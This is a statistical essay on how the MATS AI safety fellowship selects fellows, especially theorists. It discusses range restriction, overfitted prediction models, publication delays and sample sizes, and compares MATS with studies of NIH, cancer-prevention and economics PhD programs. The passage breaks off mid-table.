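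Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted the top 20% on the sum of a test score and school grades. Test scores and grades were unrelated among all applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

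MATS admits people with uneven strengths. In cohort 10.0, 14 applicants reached the final stage because of their CodeSignal results, and mentors ranked five of them, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* In earlier cohorts, each mentor chose their own fellows. One applicant recalled in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that only a few mentors had asked for a coding test or further written answers. A mentor who wanted a philosopher could therefore have accepted someone a mentor running large experiments would have rejected.

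The separate ratings hint at this trade-off. CodeSignal scores had almost no correlation with research execution (−0.09, −0.08 and −0.04 in the three cohorts), but their correlation with mission alignment was clearly negative (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). MATS concluded that CodeSignal didn't reliably predict any of the four ratings, but the combined correlation with mission alignment is about −0.25, which is unlikely to be chance. We would expect this if applicants could make up for weak coding with commitment to the mission, or the reverse. Good coders may also care less about the mission among applicants in general, which MATS could check using applicants' motivation scores.

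### How much CodeSignal could still predict

MATS's figures can be used to estimate how much selection could have weakened the link between CodeSignal scores and later results. The AUCs for admission were good but far from perfect, so the scores of admitted and rejected applicants overlapped a lot. If scores follow a bell curve, their spread among those admitted was about 87% to 94% of the spread among everyone who took the test. Range restriction of that size would lower a correlation of 0.5 only to about 0.46, so it can't explain the near-zero correlations by itself.

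Compensating strengths could explain more. Suppose that each applicant has an overall standing on which MATS selects, and that MATS takes roughly the top tenth. The correlation between CodeSignal and ratings then disappears among fellows if its true value among applicants is about

*0.83 × a × s*

where *a* is the correlation between CodeSignal and the overall standing, *s* is the correlation between that standing and mentors' ratings, and 0.83 comes from how selective the program is. The AUCs imply that *a* was about 0.4 in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 and 0.54 in 9.0. Nobody knows *s*, so the table gives the hidden correlation for three possible values.

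| How well overall standing predicts ratings (*s*) | Cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Selection could hide a true correlation of 0.3 in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0 only if *s* were about 0.9, and hardly any selection process predicts performance that well. If *s* is a more ordinary 0.5, the three cohorts together suggest a true correlation between CodeSignal scores and ratings of around 0.1, and probably no more than about 0.2.

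MATS's claim that CodeSignal scores don't predict performance is slightly overstated, but a strong link is unlikely. The claim is sound if it means that a higher score is a poor reason to prefer one of two applicants who are both close to admission. It is less certain for people with very low scores, because those who became fellows usually had other strengths. If MATS stopped testing coding, it might admit weak coders without such strengths, and the current data include very few of them.

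The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because a single mentor's opinion is very noisy, which weakens its correlation with any other measure. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* uses a different measure, a five-hour research-engineering test for applicants to a stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Among the 87 people who finished the test, its correlation with CodeSignal was 0.15, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.36. MATS cautions that these people had already passed several rounds of selection, and the same caution applies to fellows, who had passed every round.

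### The rest of the application

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* predicts mentors' ratings from CodeSignal, education, and counts of the applicant's skills at three levels, as judged by a language model. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it adds reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. MATS summarises this as "<25%", although two of the three figures are higher.

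The error matters less than it seems, because all three figures are inflated. A model with enough predictors can fit any small group fairly well, even if the predictors are random numbers. With *p* random predictors and *n* people, it will explain *p/(n − 1)* of the variation on average. The usual correction is

*adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)*

where *R²* is the share explained. For cohort 9.0, that is 1 − 0.736 × 54/45, or about 12%.

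| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors | Share explained | Expected from random numbers | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 8% | 9% | −1% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

A negative figure means the model did slightly worse than random numbers usually would. After the correction, all three results are below 25%. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports smaller samples for the first two cohorts (37 and 58 people), but using those would change the adjusted shares only to −7% and 22%.

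Even the adjusted figures overstate how well the model would work on new applicants. They estimate how well the best possible weights would do, and about 60 people are too few to find those weights. By another standard formula, the model fitted to cohort 8.0 would explain about 12% of the variation among new fellows of the same kind, and the models for the other two cohorts would explain none.

A simpler model, using only the four reviewers' scores, is more encouraging. It explained 16% of the variation in 8.0 and 18% in 9.0, according to MATS's comparison of review methods. With only four predictors, the correction is smaller, and the adjusted share is about 12% in both cohorts. The language model's counts alone explained 5% and 6%, about what random numbers would. The comparison shows that people who read the applications noticed something that mentors later noticed too. It doesn't show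 that people are better at this than AI, because the counts were a cut-down version of the method used in 10.0.

In its history of the selection process, MATS describes cohort 8.0 as fully decentralised, with each stream reviewing its own applicants, yet central review scores exist for that cohort. Reviewers may have scored those applications afterwards. This needs checking, because if they already knew who had got in or done well, the scores would seem more predictive than they were.

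References added almost nothing to reviewers' scores as predictors of mentor evaluations. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows in 9.0 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65, against 7.31 for the others, but including this in the model didn't improve on predictions from the reviewers' scores alone. Only nine fellows had a referee from an academic field outside machine learning, such as mathematics or physics. Their average was the highest, at 7.90, which might interest someone looking for theorists, but with so many referee categories, one was likely to stand out by chance.

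Explaining 12% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Given two fellows, the one with the better application would get the better rating about 61% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance. MATS concludes that fine ranking among the best applicants is "largely guesswork".

But this applies to people who were admitted. Zimmermann and colleagues quote the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people selected. Reviewers may be much better at telling a promising applicant from a hopeless one. MATS has the scores of rejected applicants, so it could correct for this statistically. In simulations by Zimmermann and colleagues with 100 people admitted out of 1,000, the better correction methods were nearly right on average, but a single estimate could easily be off by 0.2, so MATS would need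 to combine several cohorts. It would also need a record of everything that influenced its decisions, including mentors' impressions from interviews.

### Publications and the time they take

Publications are the only later results in the analysis that don't depend on a mentor's opinion or an alumnus's reply to a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.75 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. The analysts tested each model on the same people they had used to fit it, so these AUCs don't show that MATS could tell in advance who would publish. MATS acknowledges that the results would be worse for anyone else.

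The models might predict no better than chance. The 9.0 model covers 87 people, 13 of whom the analysts counted as having published. A model that used nine random numbers for each person would typically reach an AUC of about 0.75 on those people, the same as the real one. With five random numbers and the 42 people in 6.0, it would reach about 0.70, compared with the real model's 0.72. All four confidence intervals lie entirely above 0.5, but they don't account for this kind of overfitting. MATS could get a fairer result by fitting a model to one cohort and testing it on the next.

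The models also leave out many of the most successful fellows. MATS lists fellows who went on to the extension separately, and the analysts fitted models only to the main phases. For the three older cohorts, the models therefore cover only fellows who didn't go on to the extension. Those who did were much more likely to publish.

| Program | Published, main phase only | Published, went on to extension | Share of both groups |
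|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | None listed yet | 14% |

As in the 2025 survey, much of the difference between 31 of 33 in 6.1 and 12 of 87 in 9.0 comes from how long people had to publish. MATS estimates that the 9.0 fellows had about six months and those who started in 6.0 had about two years. The fellows in 6.1 had also earned a place on the extension and received more funding and mentoring. When the two groups from each program are combined, the shares for programs 6 and 7 are almost identical. The 8.0 fellows' lower share is no reason for alarm, because less than a year had passed since their main program ended.

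The problem would last much longer for theorists. Suppose that half of experimenters publish within 9 months and half of theorists within 30, and that each group's monthly chance of a first publication stays constant. After six months, 37% of experimenters and 13% of theorists would have published. The figures would be 84% and 43% after two years, and 99% and 75% after five. In a model fitted to the six-month results, coding experience would predict publication because experimenters have more of it. If MATS used that model for selection, it would reject applicants because theoretical work takes longer to publish.

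In a comment on *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, MATS said it was hard to judge the impact of a fellow's work until 3 to 12 months after the program. That wait is probably too short for most theorists. Analysts could at least give everyone the same amount of time by counting only what each person published within two years of finishing. For people who finished less than two years ago, they could use survival analysis, a set of methods from medicine that count each person only for as long as researchers have followed them.

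### What carries over to theorists

None of these models was fitted to theorists alone. The CodeSignal result may include few theorists, since 77 of the 275 rated fellows in cohorts 7.0 to 9.0 had no usable score. Many of the 77 probably worked on policy or theory with mentors who had no use for a coding test. MATS no longer gives Theory track applicants a central coding test, and they go straight to choosing streams. Whether CodeSignal predicts ratings therefore makes little difference to how MATS selects theorists now.

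The composite score from MATS 10.0 is not much use for selecting theorists either. MATS designed it for the Empirical track, and mathematics counts for only 7% of it. The Alignment Research Center, which wants mathematically strong fellows, tended to rank applicants with higher composite scores lower. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports a correlation of −0.52, but this covers only six applicants, too few to show much.

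Good theory applicants may well be hard to rank precisely too. Theorists' results also depend on the mentor and the problem, and experts disagree more about theory than about experiments. But a theorist's application can include a proof or an essay, which is a small sample of the job. A coding test is less like an experimental researcher's job, because it leaves out the choice of experiment. Theory mentors who read such proofs and essays carefully might be able to rank applicants better than MATS's models could, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

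Reviewers' scores for research independence are worth trying, because MATS found them promising in 8.0 and 9.0 and theorists often have to choose their own direction. But testing one trait at a time could mislead analysts. The mentor of MATS's trust stream, for example, multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill. If that mentor accepted only applicants whose product was about 25, the fellows might score 9 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 9. Neither skill alone would then predict which fellows did best, even though an applicant lacking either one would have had no chance.

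Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated a similar case, graduate admissions in which performance depended on the product of two traits. Each trait had a correlation of about 0.5 with performance among all applicants. These correlations were weaker among admitted students, and a useful trait could even appear harmful in that group if the admissions committee gave the traits the wrong weights. To test the mentor's rule properly, MATS would need to score both skills for every applicant to the stream, including those it rejects.

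## How few theorists the records contain

Even if MATS scored every theory applicant on both philosophical and mathematical skill, it would have few theorists to learn from. The fullest count is for summer 2026, in *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | All applicants | Chose Empirical | Chose Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 1,683 | 687 |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 1,592 | 600 |
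| Reached the last stage | 804 | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 126 | 107 | 36 |

MATS lets applicants choose as many tracks as they like, so many people appear in both of the last two columns. Of the 126 people with offers, 19 had not chosen Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 in the Theory column had also chosen Empirical. All 36 might have, because the 19 could have applied for policy, governance or computing infrastructure instead. An engineer who chose Theory out of curiosity and then joined a stream on AI control would be one of the 36.

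The number of places in theory streams is therefore unknown. MATS could easily publish it, because it knows which stream each person joined. It used that information in *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* to report that 40 of the 108 people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream.

Theory applicants were also more likely to end up on the waitlist. Streams ranked 75 people who had chosen Theory, and 36 of them (48%) got an offer, compared with 90 of the 114 ranked applicants (79%) who had not chosen it. The other 39 Theory applicants made up most of the 63-person waitlist.

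Theory mentors probably ranked more people than they could supervise. According to MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, Abram Demski and Richard Ngo each ranked 13 applicants, ARC ranked six and the singular learning theory stream ranked five. These four streams ranked at most 37 different people, so at least 38 of the 75 must have got their rankings only from smaller theory streams or empirical ones.

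The 229 is the least reliable figure in the Theory column. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 791 Empirical applicants at the last stage, compared with 638 in the table above, and the total in the matching analysis is 1,059 people instead of 804. If the Theory figure is too low by a similar proportion, the real number is 280 to 300.

### Scores designed for experimenters

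MATS calculated its composite score for the Empirical track as

*0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was only adjacent to the streams they had applied to, and by 0.60 if it was distant. A mathematician who applied to empirical streams could lose 20 points out of 100 this way, nearly three times as many as a perfect mathematics score could add.

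MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* uses the parts of this score to study what different kinds of streams look for, but it includes only the 34 streams open to Empirical applicants. Empirical interpretability streams put the most weight on mathematics. Between two applicants with the same other scores, the one who scored a standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of being ranked. This may hint at what theory mentors want, but the data come from mentors who run experiments.

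A leftover group called "misc" had one stream, which ranked four of its 178 applicants. MATS fitted a model only where at least five ranked applicants had complete scores, so this group has none. Yet MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* calls the group "foundational/misc" and reports that it values machine-learning engineering. That claim may come from an earlier way of grouping the streams. Because no model supports it, it doesn't show what theory mentors want.

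MATS already has enough applications to fit a model for theory. It has 75 ranked Theory applicants, more than in any of the groups it did model (41, 60 and 59). It would have to separate applicants ranked by theory streams from those ranked only by empirical streams, and score them all on something more relevant, such as the quality of a proof. The model would then show which applicants theory mentors choose, but not whether those are good choices.

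### Theorists in earlier cohorts

MATS hasn't published a count of theorists for earlier cohorts, but some of its breakdowns come close. The table combines MATS's comment on its winter 2023–24 program, its account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024–25, and the cohort size in its *summer 2025*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Closest category | People in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Agent foundations | About 5 (8%) |
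| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | Formal verification | About 2 (3%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | Agency | 10 (13%) |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | None published | 8 to 13, if the share was 8–13% |
| Summer 2026 | 126 offers | Chose Theory | 36 (29%) |

The ten "agency" fellows were probably not all theorists, because the category also covered value learning and shard theory, the study of how training shapes an AI system's values. The six agency mentors listed by MATS included Andreea Bobu, who works on how robots learn from people, but not Wentworth, Soares or Kosoy, the theorists who had mentored earlier cohorts. The apparent jump to 29% in 2026 is mostly due to MATS switching from counting fellows by their mentor's subject to counting the boxes applicants ticked.

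The people who chose the mentors may have influenced these numbers. Only one of the 12 advisers who rated prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 worked on agent foundations. At least three advisers rated nearly every application, so a prospective agent foundations mentor usually needed support from people in other fields. But MATS paid special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas, and it accepted 6 of the 15 agency applicants (40%), close to the 44% it accepted overall.

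MATS had supported 446 fellows by early 2026. If 8 to 13% were theorists, there were about 36 to 58 of them. The number could be higher because the first cohorts did more theory.

### How many theorists a study would need

Suppose MATS wants to know whether applicants who have already written a substantial proof are more likely to stay in theory. In reality, 60% of those who have written one stay, and 40% of the others. Researchers usually want a study that would find a real difference 80% of the time, and would report one only 5% of the time if there were none. The number of people needed in each group is

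*n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. For 60% and 40%, this gives 97 people per group, or 194 altogether. If only a fifth of theorists had written a proof, the study would need about 300, because the smaller group would limit its precision.

To detect a correlation *r* between, for example, a proof-writing score and the quality of later work, a study needs about

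*n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh r)²*

people. The table converts these numbers into MATS cohorts. The row for a correlation of 0.2 also covers the comparison between 40% and 60%, which is an effect of the same size.

| Correlation | Theorists needed | Cohorts, at 5 theorists each | Cohorts, at 10 each | Cohorts, at 36 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 39 | 20 | 6 |

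MATS now starts about three cohorts a year. With ten theorists in each, it would take three years to recruit 85 and almost seven to recruit 194. With five in each, those times would be about six and 13 years. MATS would then have to wait several more years to see what the last cohort went on to do.

Range restriction and survey nonresponse, both described earlier, make the wait longer. Range restriction can shrink a correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, so even a very useful test could need 194 fellows. At the 2024 survey's 46% response rate, MATS would need 422 theorists to get 194 replies, which would take 14 years at ten theorists per cohort.

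MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* used three samples to predict mentors' ratings. Even with fellows from every track, each sample had fewer than the 85 people needed to detect a correlation of 0.3.

A study of the theorists available now, with 25 in each group, would detect a difference between 40% and 60% only about 29% of the time. It would also exaggerate any difference it found, because a gap has to reach roughly 28 percentage points to be statistically significant in groups that small. Organisers who read only the significant results would give proofs too much weight.

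### Four successes out of six

Suppose a cohort has six agent foundations fellows and four are still doing theory three years later. The rate is 67%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 30% to 90%, using Wilson's method, which MATS also appears to use. If one more fellow had stayed, the rate would be 83%, and if one more had left, it would be 50%. If 40 of 60 fellows were still doing theory, the rate would be the same, but the interval would run from 54% to 77%.

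A group with no successes is just as easy to over-interpret. If none of six fellows with economics degrees stayed in theory, the true rate for economics graduates could still be as high as 39%. An organiser who stopped admitting them would be acting on very little evidence.

Correlations within a single stream are no better evidence. Ngo's stream has no required qualifications, and MATS quotes him as wanting people capable of "very clear and curious thinking". Yet the applicants he ranked highest tended to have better mathematics scores, with a correlation of 0.67. With only 13 people, the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.89. MATS also compared rankings with five attributes in up to 25 streams, so it was bound to find some large correlations by chance. It calls the figures for single streams only suggestive.

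### If a few people matter most

These calculations count every theorist equally. In a discussion of MATS's summer 2023 program, which had 60 fellows, a reader suspected that the best one to five were responsible for most of its impact. MATS thought this was plausible and wanted to investigate. After the next cohort, MATS said its application process was demanding because it expected most of its impact to come from the most promising applicants. It hasn't published a measured distribution of impact, so this is still an informed guess.

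If the guess is right, averages can lead a program to select the wrong type of theorist. Suppose it can choose between two types. Every steady theorist produces work worth 2 points. One in 20 long shots produces work worth 100, and the others produce nothing useful. Long shots are worth 5 points each on average, so the program should prefer them. But if it has had only 20 long shots so far, there is a 36% chance that none of them succeeded. The organisers would then see averages of 2 for steady theorists and 0 for long shots, and would stop admitting the better type.

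A study of who stays in the field would favor steady theorists even if it covered thousands of people, because it would count the person with 100 points as one success. Mentors' ratings are similarly limited because the average is above 7 out of 10, which makes the highest possible rating less than one and a half times the average. A mentor who thought one fellow was worth twenty others could not record that.

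MATS wrote that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant", because mentors have little time. In its survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would have slowed their own projects. That is a good reason to keep cohorts small. But if a few people account for most of the impact, rejecting one of them is the worst selection mistake. With a fixed number of places, a program should then accept more weak fellows in order to miss fewer exceptional ones.

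### Pooling programs and keeping better records

Organisers can get a larger sample by combining programs. By the counts given earlier, PIBBSS had about 20 fellows doing conceptual work in its first two years, Refine had five participants and AFFINE's seminar had 30. Adding the 36 to 58 from MATS gives roughly 90 to 110 people, which is in principle enough to detect a correlation of 0.3. The real total would be lower, because some people attended more than one program and some AFFINE participants never meant to become researchers.

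The analysts would have to compare people within each program before combining the results. PIBBSS admits many academics who have a university post to return to, while many MATS fellows have only an undergraduate degree. If the programs were pooled in one table, a difference between them might make it look as if having a PhD leads people to leave alignment for academia.

Better measures would also help, because noise in the outcome weakens every correlation. Suppose one judge rates each theorist's later work, two judges' ratings typically correlate at 0.5, and an application score correlates at 0.3 with a single judge's rating. Hiring two more judges would be much quicker than waiting for three more cohorts. Averaging the three judges' ratings of each person would raise the correlation to about 0.37, so the study would need 56 theorists instead of 85.

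Researchers could borrow a method from the study of rare diseases, starting with the exceptional theorists and comparing their applications with those of ordinary fellows from the same cohorts. If one theorist in 12 is exceptional, a pool of 100 would contain about eight. Comparing those eight with 32 others would have a good chance of revealing a trait shared by three quarters of the exceptional group and a quarter of the rest, but it would miss most smaller differences.

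Detailed records of individuals can also test some rules that averages can't. One clear exception would refute an organiser's belief that nobody can do excellent theory without a PhD. The rule that multiplies philosophical skill by mathematical skill is harder to refute, because the mentor allows that someone excellent at philosophy with almost no mathematics "could be an OK fit". Outstanding work by several such people would still count against the rule.

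The most useful records would include what applicants wrote. In winter 2023–24, the mentor David "davidad" Dalrymple asked applicants to name their favorite formalisation of a stochastic hybrid system (a model that combines gradual change, sudden jumps and chance) and explain their choice. The answers show how people judge definitions before any mentor has taught them. If MATS kept the answers, a theorist could now read them without the names, predict who would do good work, and compare the predictions with what each person went on to do.

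## Studies that also follow people who were not admitted

To check such predictions, researchers would have to find out what happened to the applicants Dalrymple rejected as well as those he accepted. MATS, PIBBSS, Refine and AI Safety Camp have all published what their participants went on to do, but without a comparison group of rejected applicants. Researchers in medicine and economics have followed rejected applicants for years, in one case for whole careers.

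### Each question needs its own comparison group

To estimate a program's effect, researchers want to compare fellows with rejected applicants who are as similar to them as possible, such as those who missed an offer by one place. Applicants the program rejected at first glance are a poor comparison because they would probably have had different careers from the fellows anyway.

To learn whom to select, researchers need data on applicants of every standard, from weak to outstanding. The applicants also need to have had the same training, or the program's effect will be confused with the selectors' judgement. Suppose 200 applicants receive scores that don't predict success. Without the program, 10% would succeed. The program admits the 20 top scorers and raises their success rate to 50%. In the top half by score, 18 people succeed (ten of the 20 fellows and eight of the other 80), compared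 with ten in the bottom half. The score seems to predict success only because it decided who got the training. Among the rejected applicants, the success rate is 10% in both halves.

### Doctors who did research instead of going to war

During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could meet their military obligation by spending two or three years in research at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many applied to its Associate Training Programs mainly for that reason. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, traced 3,075 male medical graduates whom the NIH had interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the programs and 1,146 did not.

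After training, 69% of attendees took research-focused jobs, against 46% of the others. Attendees published an average of 78 papers over their careers, and the others published 37. Seven attendees won Nobel Prizes, and none of the others did.

When they applied, the attendees were already more likely than non-attendees to have published, to hold a PhD and to come from medical schools with a lot of NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to attendees whose records made attendance unlikely and to non-attendees whose records made it likely. If 80% of applicants with a particular record attended, each of those attendees would count 1.25 times and each non-attendee five times. After this correction, the gap in research jobs fell from 23 percentage points to 17, and attendees still published 64% more.

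Attendees were about a third more likely to choose research, since a gap of 17 percentage points means something like 69% against 52%. The abstract describes them as twice as likely, but only their odds doubled.

Interviewers may also have noticed promise that the written applications didn't show. Nobody can check this directly, because much of the paperwork is gone and there are no interview notes, but we can estimate how accurate their judgement would have had to be to explain the gap. Suppose that 80% of doctors with hidden promise and 40% of other doctors go into research, whether or not they attend the program. A 17-point gap would then require about 73% of attendees and only 30% of non-attendees to have had that promise. It would be remarkable if interviewers could separate people that well in short conversations, though weaker judgement could still account for part of the gap.

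Azoulay and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the interviewers' insight. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place largely because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Interviewers knew least about the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, yet the program's apparent effect was at least as large among them as in the whole group. In 1979 the legislature made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more students, all of whom it had interviewed and rejected. They did as well as their classmates in medical school and in their first year of further training.

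The Houston case is direct evidence about selection because applicants the school had first rejected got the same training as those it had preferred. The interviews seem to have added little, though all 50 of the rejected applicants had been strong enough to get an interview. Theory mentors who read an applicant's proof and then question the applicant about it for an hour may well learn more than those interviewers did.

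Doctors who stayed at the NIH for a third year published 106% more than non-attendees, while those who left after two years published 49% more. The extra training may have helped, but by then the mentors also knew whom they wanted to keep. Any comparison between MATS fellows who got an extension and those who didn't has the same problem of separating the effect of training from that of selection.

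### Two surveys of cancer researchers

The US National Cancer Institute's Cancer Prevention Fellowship lasts up to four years, and its organisers, like those of alignment fellowships, want people to stay in one particular field. For *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* (2015), Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues surveyed the fellowship's alumni and applicants who had been interviewed but not selected. All of these unselected applicants had done postdoctoral research elsewhere.

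Of the 119 alumni in the analysis, 52% spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15% of the 85 applicants who were not admitted. After adjustment for age, discipline, employer and other differences, the alumni's odds of doing so were five times as high. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about two to 13.

The analysis adjusted for employer, which is questionable. Nearly 40% of alumni worked at the NIH, which includes the National Cancer Institute, compared with 11% of the applicants. If the fellowship helped alumni get those jobs, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study was trying to measure. A study of theorists would have the same problem if it adjusted for whether people worked somewhere that employs theorists.

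Differences in commitment could have made the program look better than it was. Among people no longer working in cancer prevention, 22 of 38 rejected applicants gave a change of interests as a reason, compared with 2 of 14 alumni. The selection committee may have chosen people whose interests were already settled, or rejection may have led the others to look elsewhere. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, which have opposite implications for the program's effect.

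Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program*, repeated the survey in 2024. They found that 49% of alumni and 31% of applicants spent at least half their time on cancer prevention. The gap had shrunk from 37 points to 19, mostly because the applicants' share had doubled. More alumni than applicants held leadership positions (64% against 55%), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

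The fellowship may have become less important, but the applicants who replied may also have been unusually successful. Only 52 of the 320 applicants the survey reached (16%) replied, compared with 43% ten years earlier. Another 249 had died or had no working contact details. Sherrer and colleagues think people with good careers were more likely to reply, especially among those with no other connection to the program. If so, the missing replies may have made rejected applicants look more successful than they were, and so made the program look worse than it was.

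Azoulay and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty by looking people up in licensing records, online profiles and publication databases. They lost track of only 13.

### Predicting careers from applications

Economics departments choose PhD students much as fellowships choose theorists, from written applications and guesses about research potential. For *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) obtained 6,320 applications to one leading program from 2013 to 2019. They used university directories, LinkedIn and personal websites to find out where applicants went, including those the program did not admit. Of the 2,456 earlier applicants they followed to their first jobs, 52 became assistant professors at top-ten departments.

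Each applicant received one score based on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate school, and another based on what their references wrote. An applicant one standard deviation higher on the reference score had about 1.9 times the odds of getting a top-ten post, compared with 1.8 times for the GRE score.

But 43 of the 52 posts went to people who had studied at top-ten programs. These programs may have picked the best applicants, trained them better, or given them a more impressive degree. When Bai and colleagues adjusted for the program's rank and the applicant's undergraduate college, the figure for references dropped to 1.4, and the one for the GRE was no longer clearly different from 1. The higher figures include whatever the PhD programs added, while the lower ones leave out some of the applications' value in identifying who should enter those programs. The real predictive value of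 applications is probably somewhere in between.

In the same study, only applicants above the 85th percentile in the GRE's quantitative section got top-ten posts, but among applicants above that mark, those between the 90th and 94th percentiles did best. A mathematics test for theorists might likewise be useful as a minimum requirement but of little use for ranking the people who meet it.

References who had written for several applicants distinguished more sharply between applicants than references who had written only once. This could help theory programs, because there are few senior theorists and each probably recommends several people. A program could ask each theorist to rank everyone they had recommended that year, and later check the rankings against the applicants' work.

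Predictions for theorists may be less accurate, for two reasons. First, Bai and colleagues built both scores from whatever best predicted admission, so a sign of talent that committees ignored would have received almost no weight. Second, economists largely agree on which departments are best, so the people who write references, admit students and hire professors may all reward the same qualities, whereas alignment theorists disagree much more about whose work is good.

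In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues reached a much more discouraging conclusion about programs that train doctors to do research. They had data on 4,659 alumni of 80 programs, including grades, admission test scores and the length of any gap after college. They fitted their models to 70% of the alumni and tested them on the other 30%, a precaution missing from MATS's publication models. None of the models usefully predicted who would work somewhere suited to research, or who would spend at least half their time on it.

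A smaller dataset from two medical schools included the admissions committees' scores and covered 70 students who left without one or both degrees. The scores didn't help predict who would leave. Adding students' publications from their PhDs also didn't make it possible to predict where they would later work.

Everyone in both datasets had been admitted, so range restriction may have hidden much of what the applications could predict. About 1,800 people apply to these programs each year and 700 start. Researchers could look up what the other 1,100 went on to do, as Bai and colleagues did for economists. The definition of success was also broad enough to include any job in academia, even one spent mostly treating patients. About 80% of alumni were in workplaces that counted, which makes it hard for any application to predict who succeeds.

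Even so, the study shows that selectors can be confident in a sign that doesn't predict the outcome. Over 70% of program directors thought that a gap after college, which most applicants spend doing research, predicted who would finish, but Brass and colleagues found that it didn't. The share of new students who had taken a gap rose from about half to more than three quarters in a decade, partly because applicants thought it would help them get in. If theory programs announce that they favor people who have written a proof, they should expect many more applicants to have written one, and the link between having written one and being good at theory to weaken.

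### Programs closer to alignment

A student effective altruism group at Yale tried to test how it selected people for its introductory fellowship. It scored applicants in interviews and admitted roughly the top 15 each time. It later ranked the fellows by how involved they became, from those who dropped out to those who went on to lead the group. In four cohorts from 2019 and 2020, the correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

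Critics objected that the group had measured only people it admitted, so range restriction could have hidden a real link. The organisers replied that in two of the four cohorts they interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them. That weakens the objection, but the cohorts, with about 15 fellows each, are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the interviews.

Following the rejected applicants would not have helped much, because the group measured involvement by activities such as attending its own events and joining its committee. It knew of only about three rejected applicants who had become involved, and all three had applied again and got in. A study of theorists would have the same flaw if it counted papers written with MATS mentors, so it should measure an outcome that people can reach without the program.

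The Yale group later admitted everyone it interviewed. Because interview scores no longer affected who took part, the group could compare high and low scorers who had been through the same program, as in Houston. This is an easy and convincing way to test selection if a program has enough room. But it leaves no one outside the program to compare with participants, so it can't show what taking part changed.

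BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, used applicants' stated plans in place of a comparison group. Of the 342 people accepted for its 2022 alignment course, 18 were already working on AI safety when they applied and 123 were doing so by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career on their application forms. BlueDot believed that most of those 20 would not have entered the field without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 find work sooner or do it better.

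Plans written down in advance are much better evidence than memories collected years later. But some of the 20 might have entered a growing field anyway, and some of the 85 might have given up. The course had 450 applications, so BlueDot could have followed up about 108 more. Of the accepted people who weren't already in the field, 32% moved into it. If 25% of similar people would have done so without the course, the course added about 24 people. If only 10% would have, it added about 73.

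### A study MATS could run

MATS already has most of the records it would need for a study of theorists. By MATS's main count, the last stage of selection for summer 2026 ended like this:

| Result | All applicants | Chose Theory |
|---|---|---|
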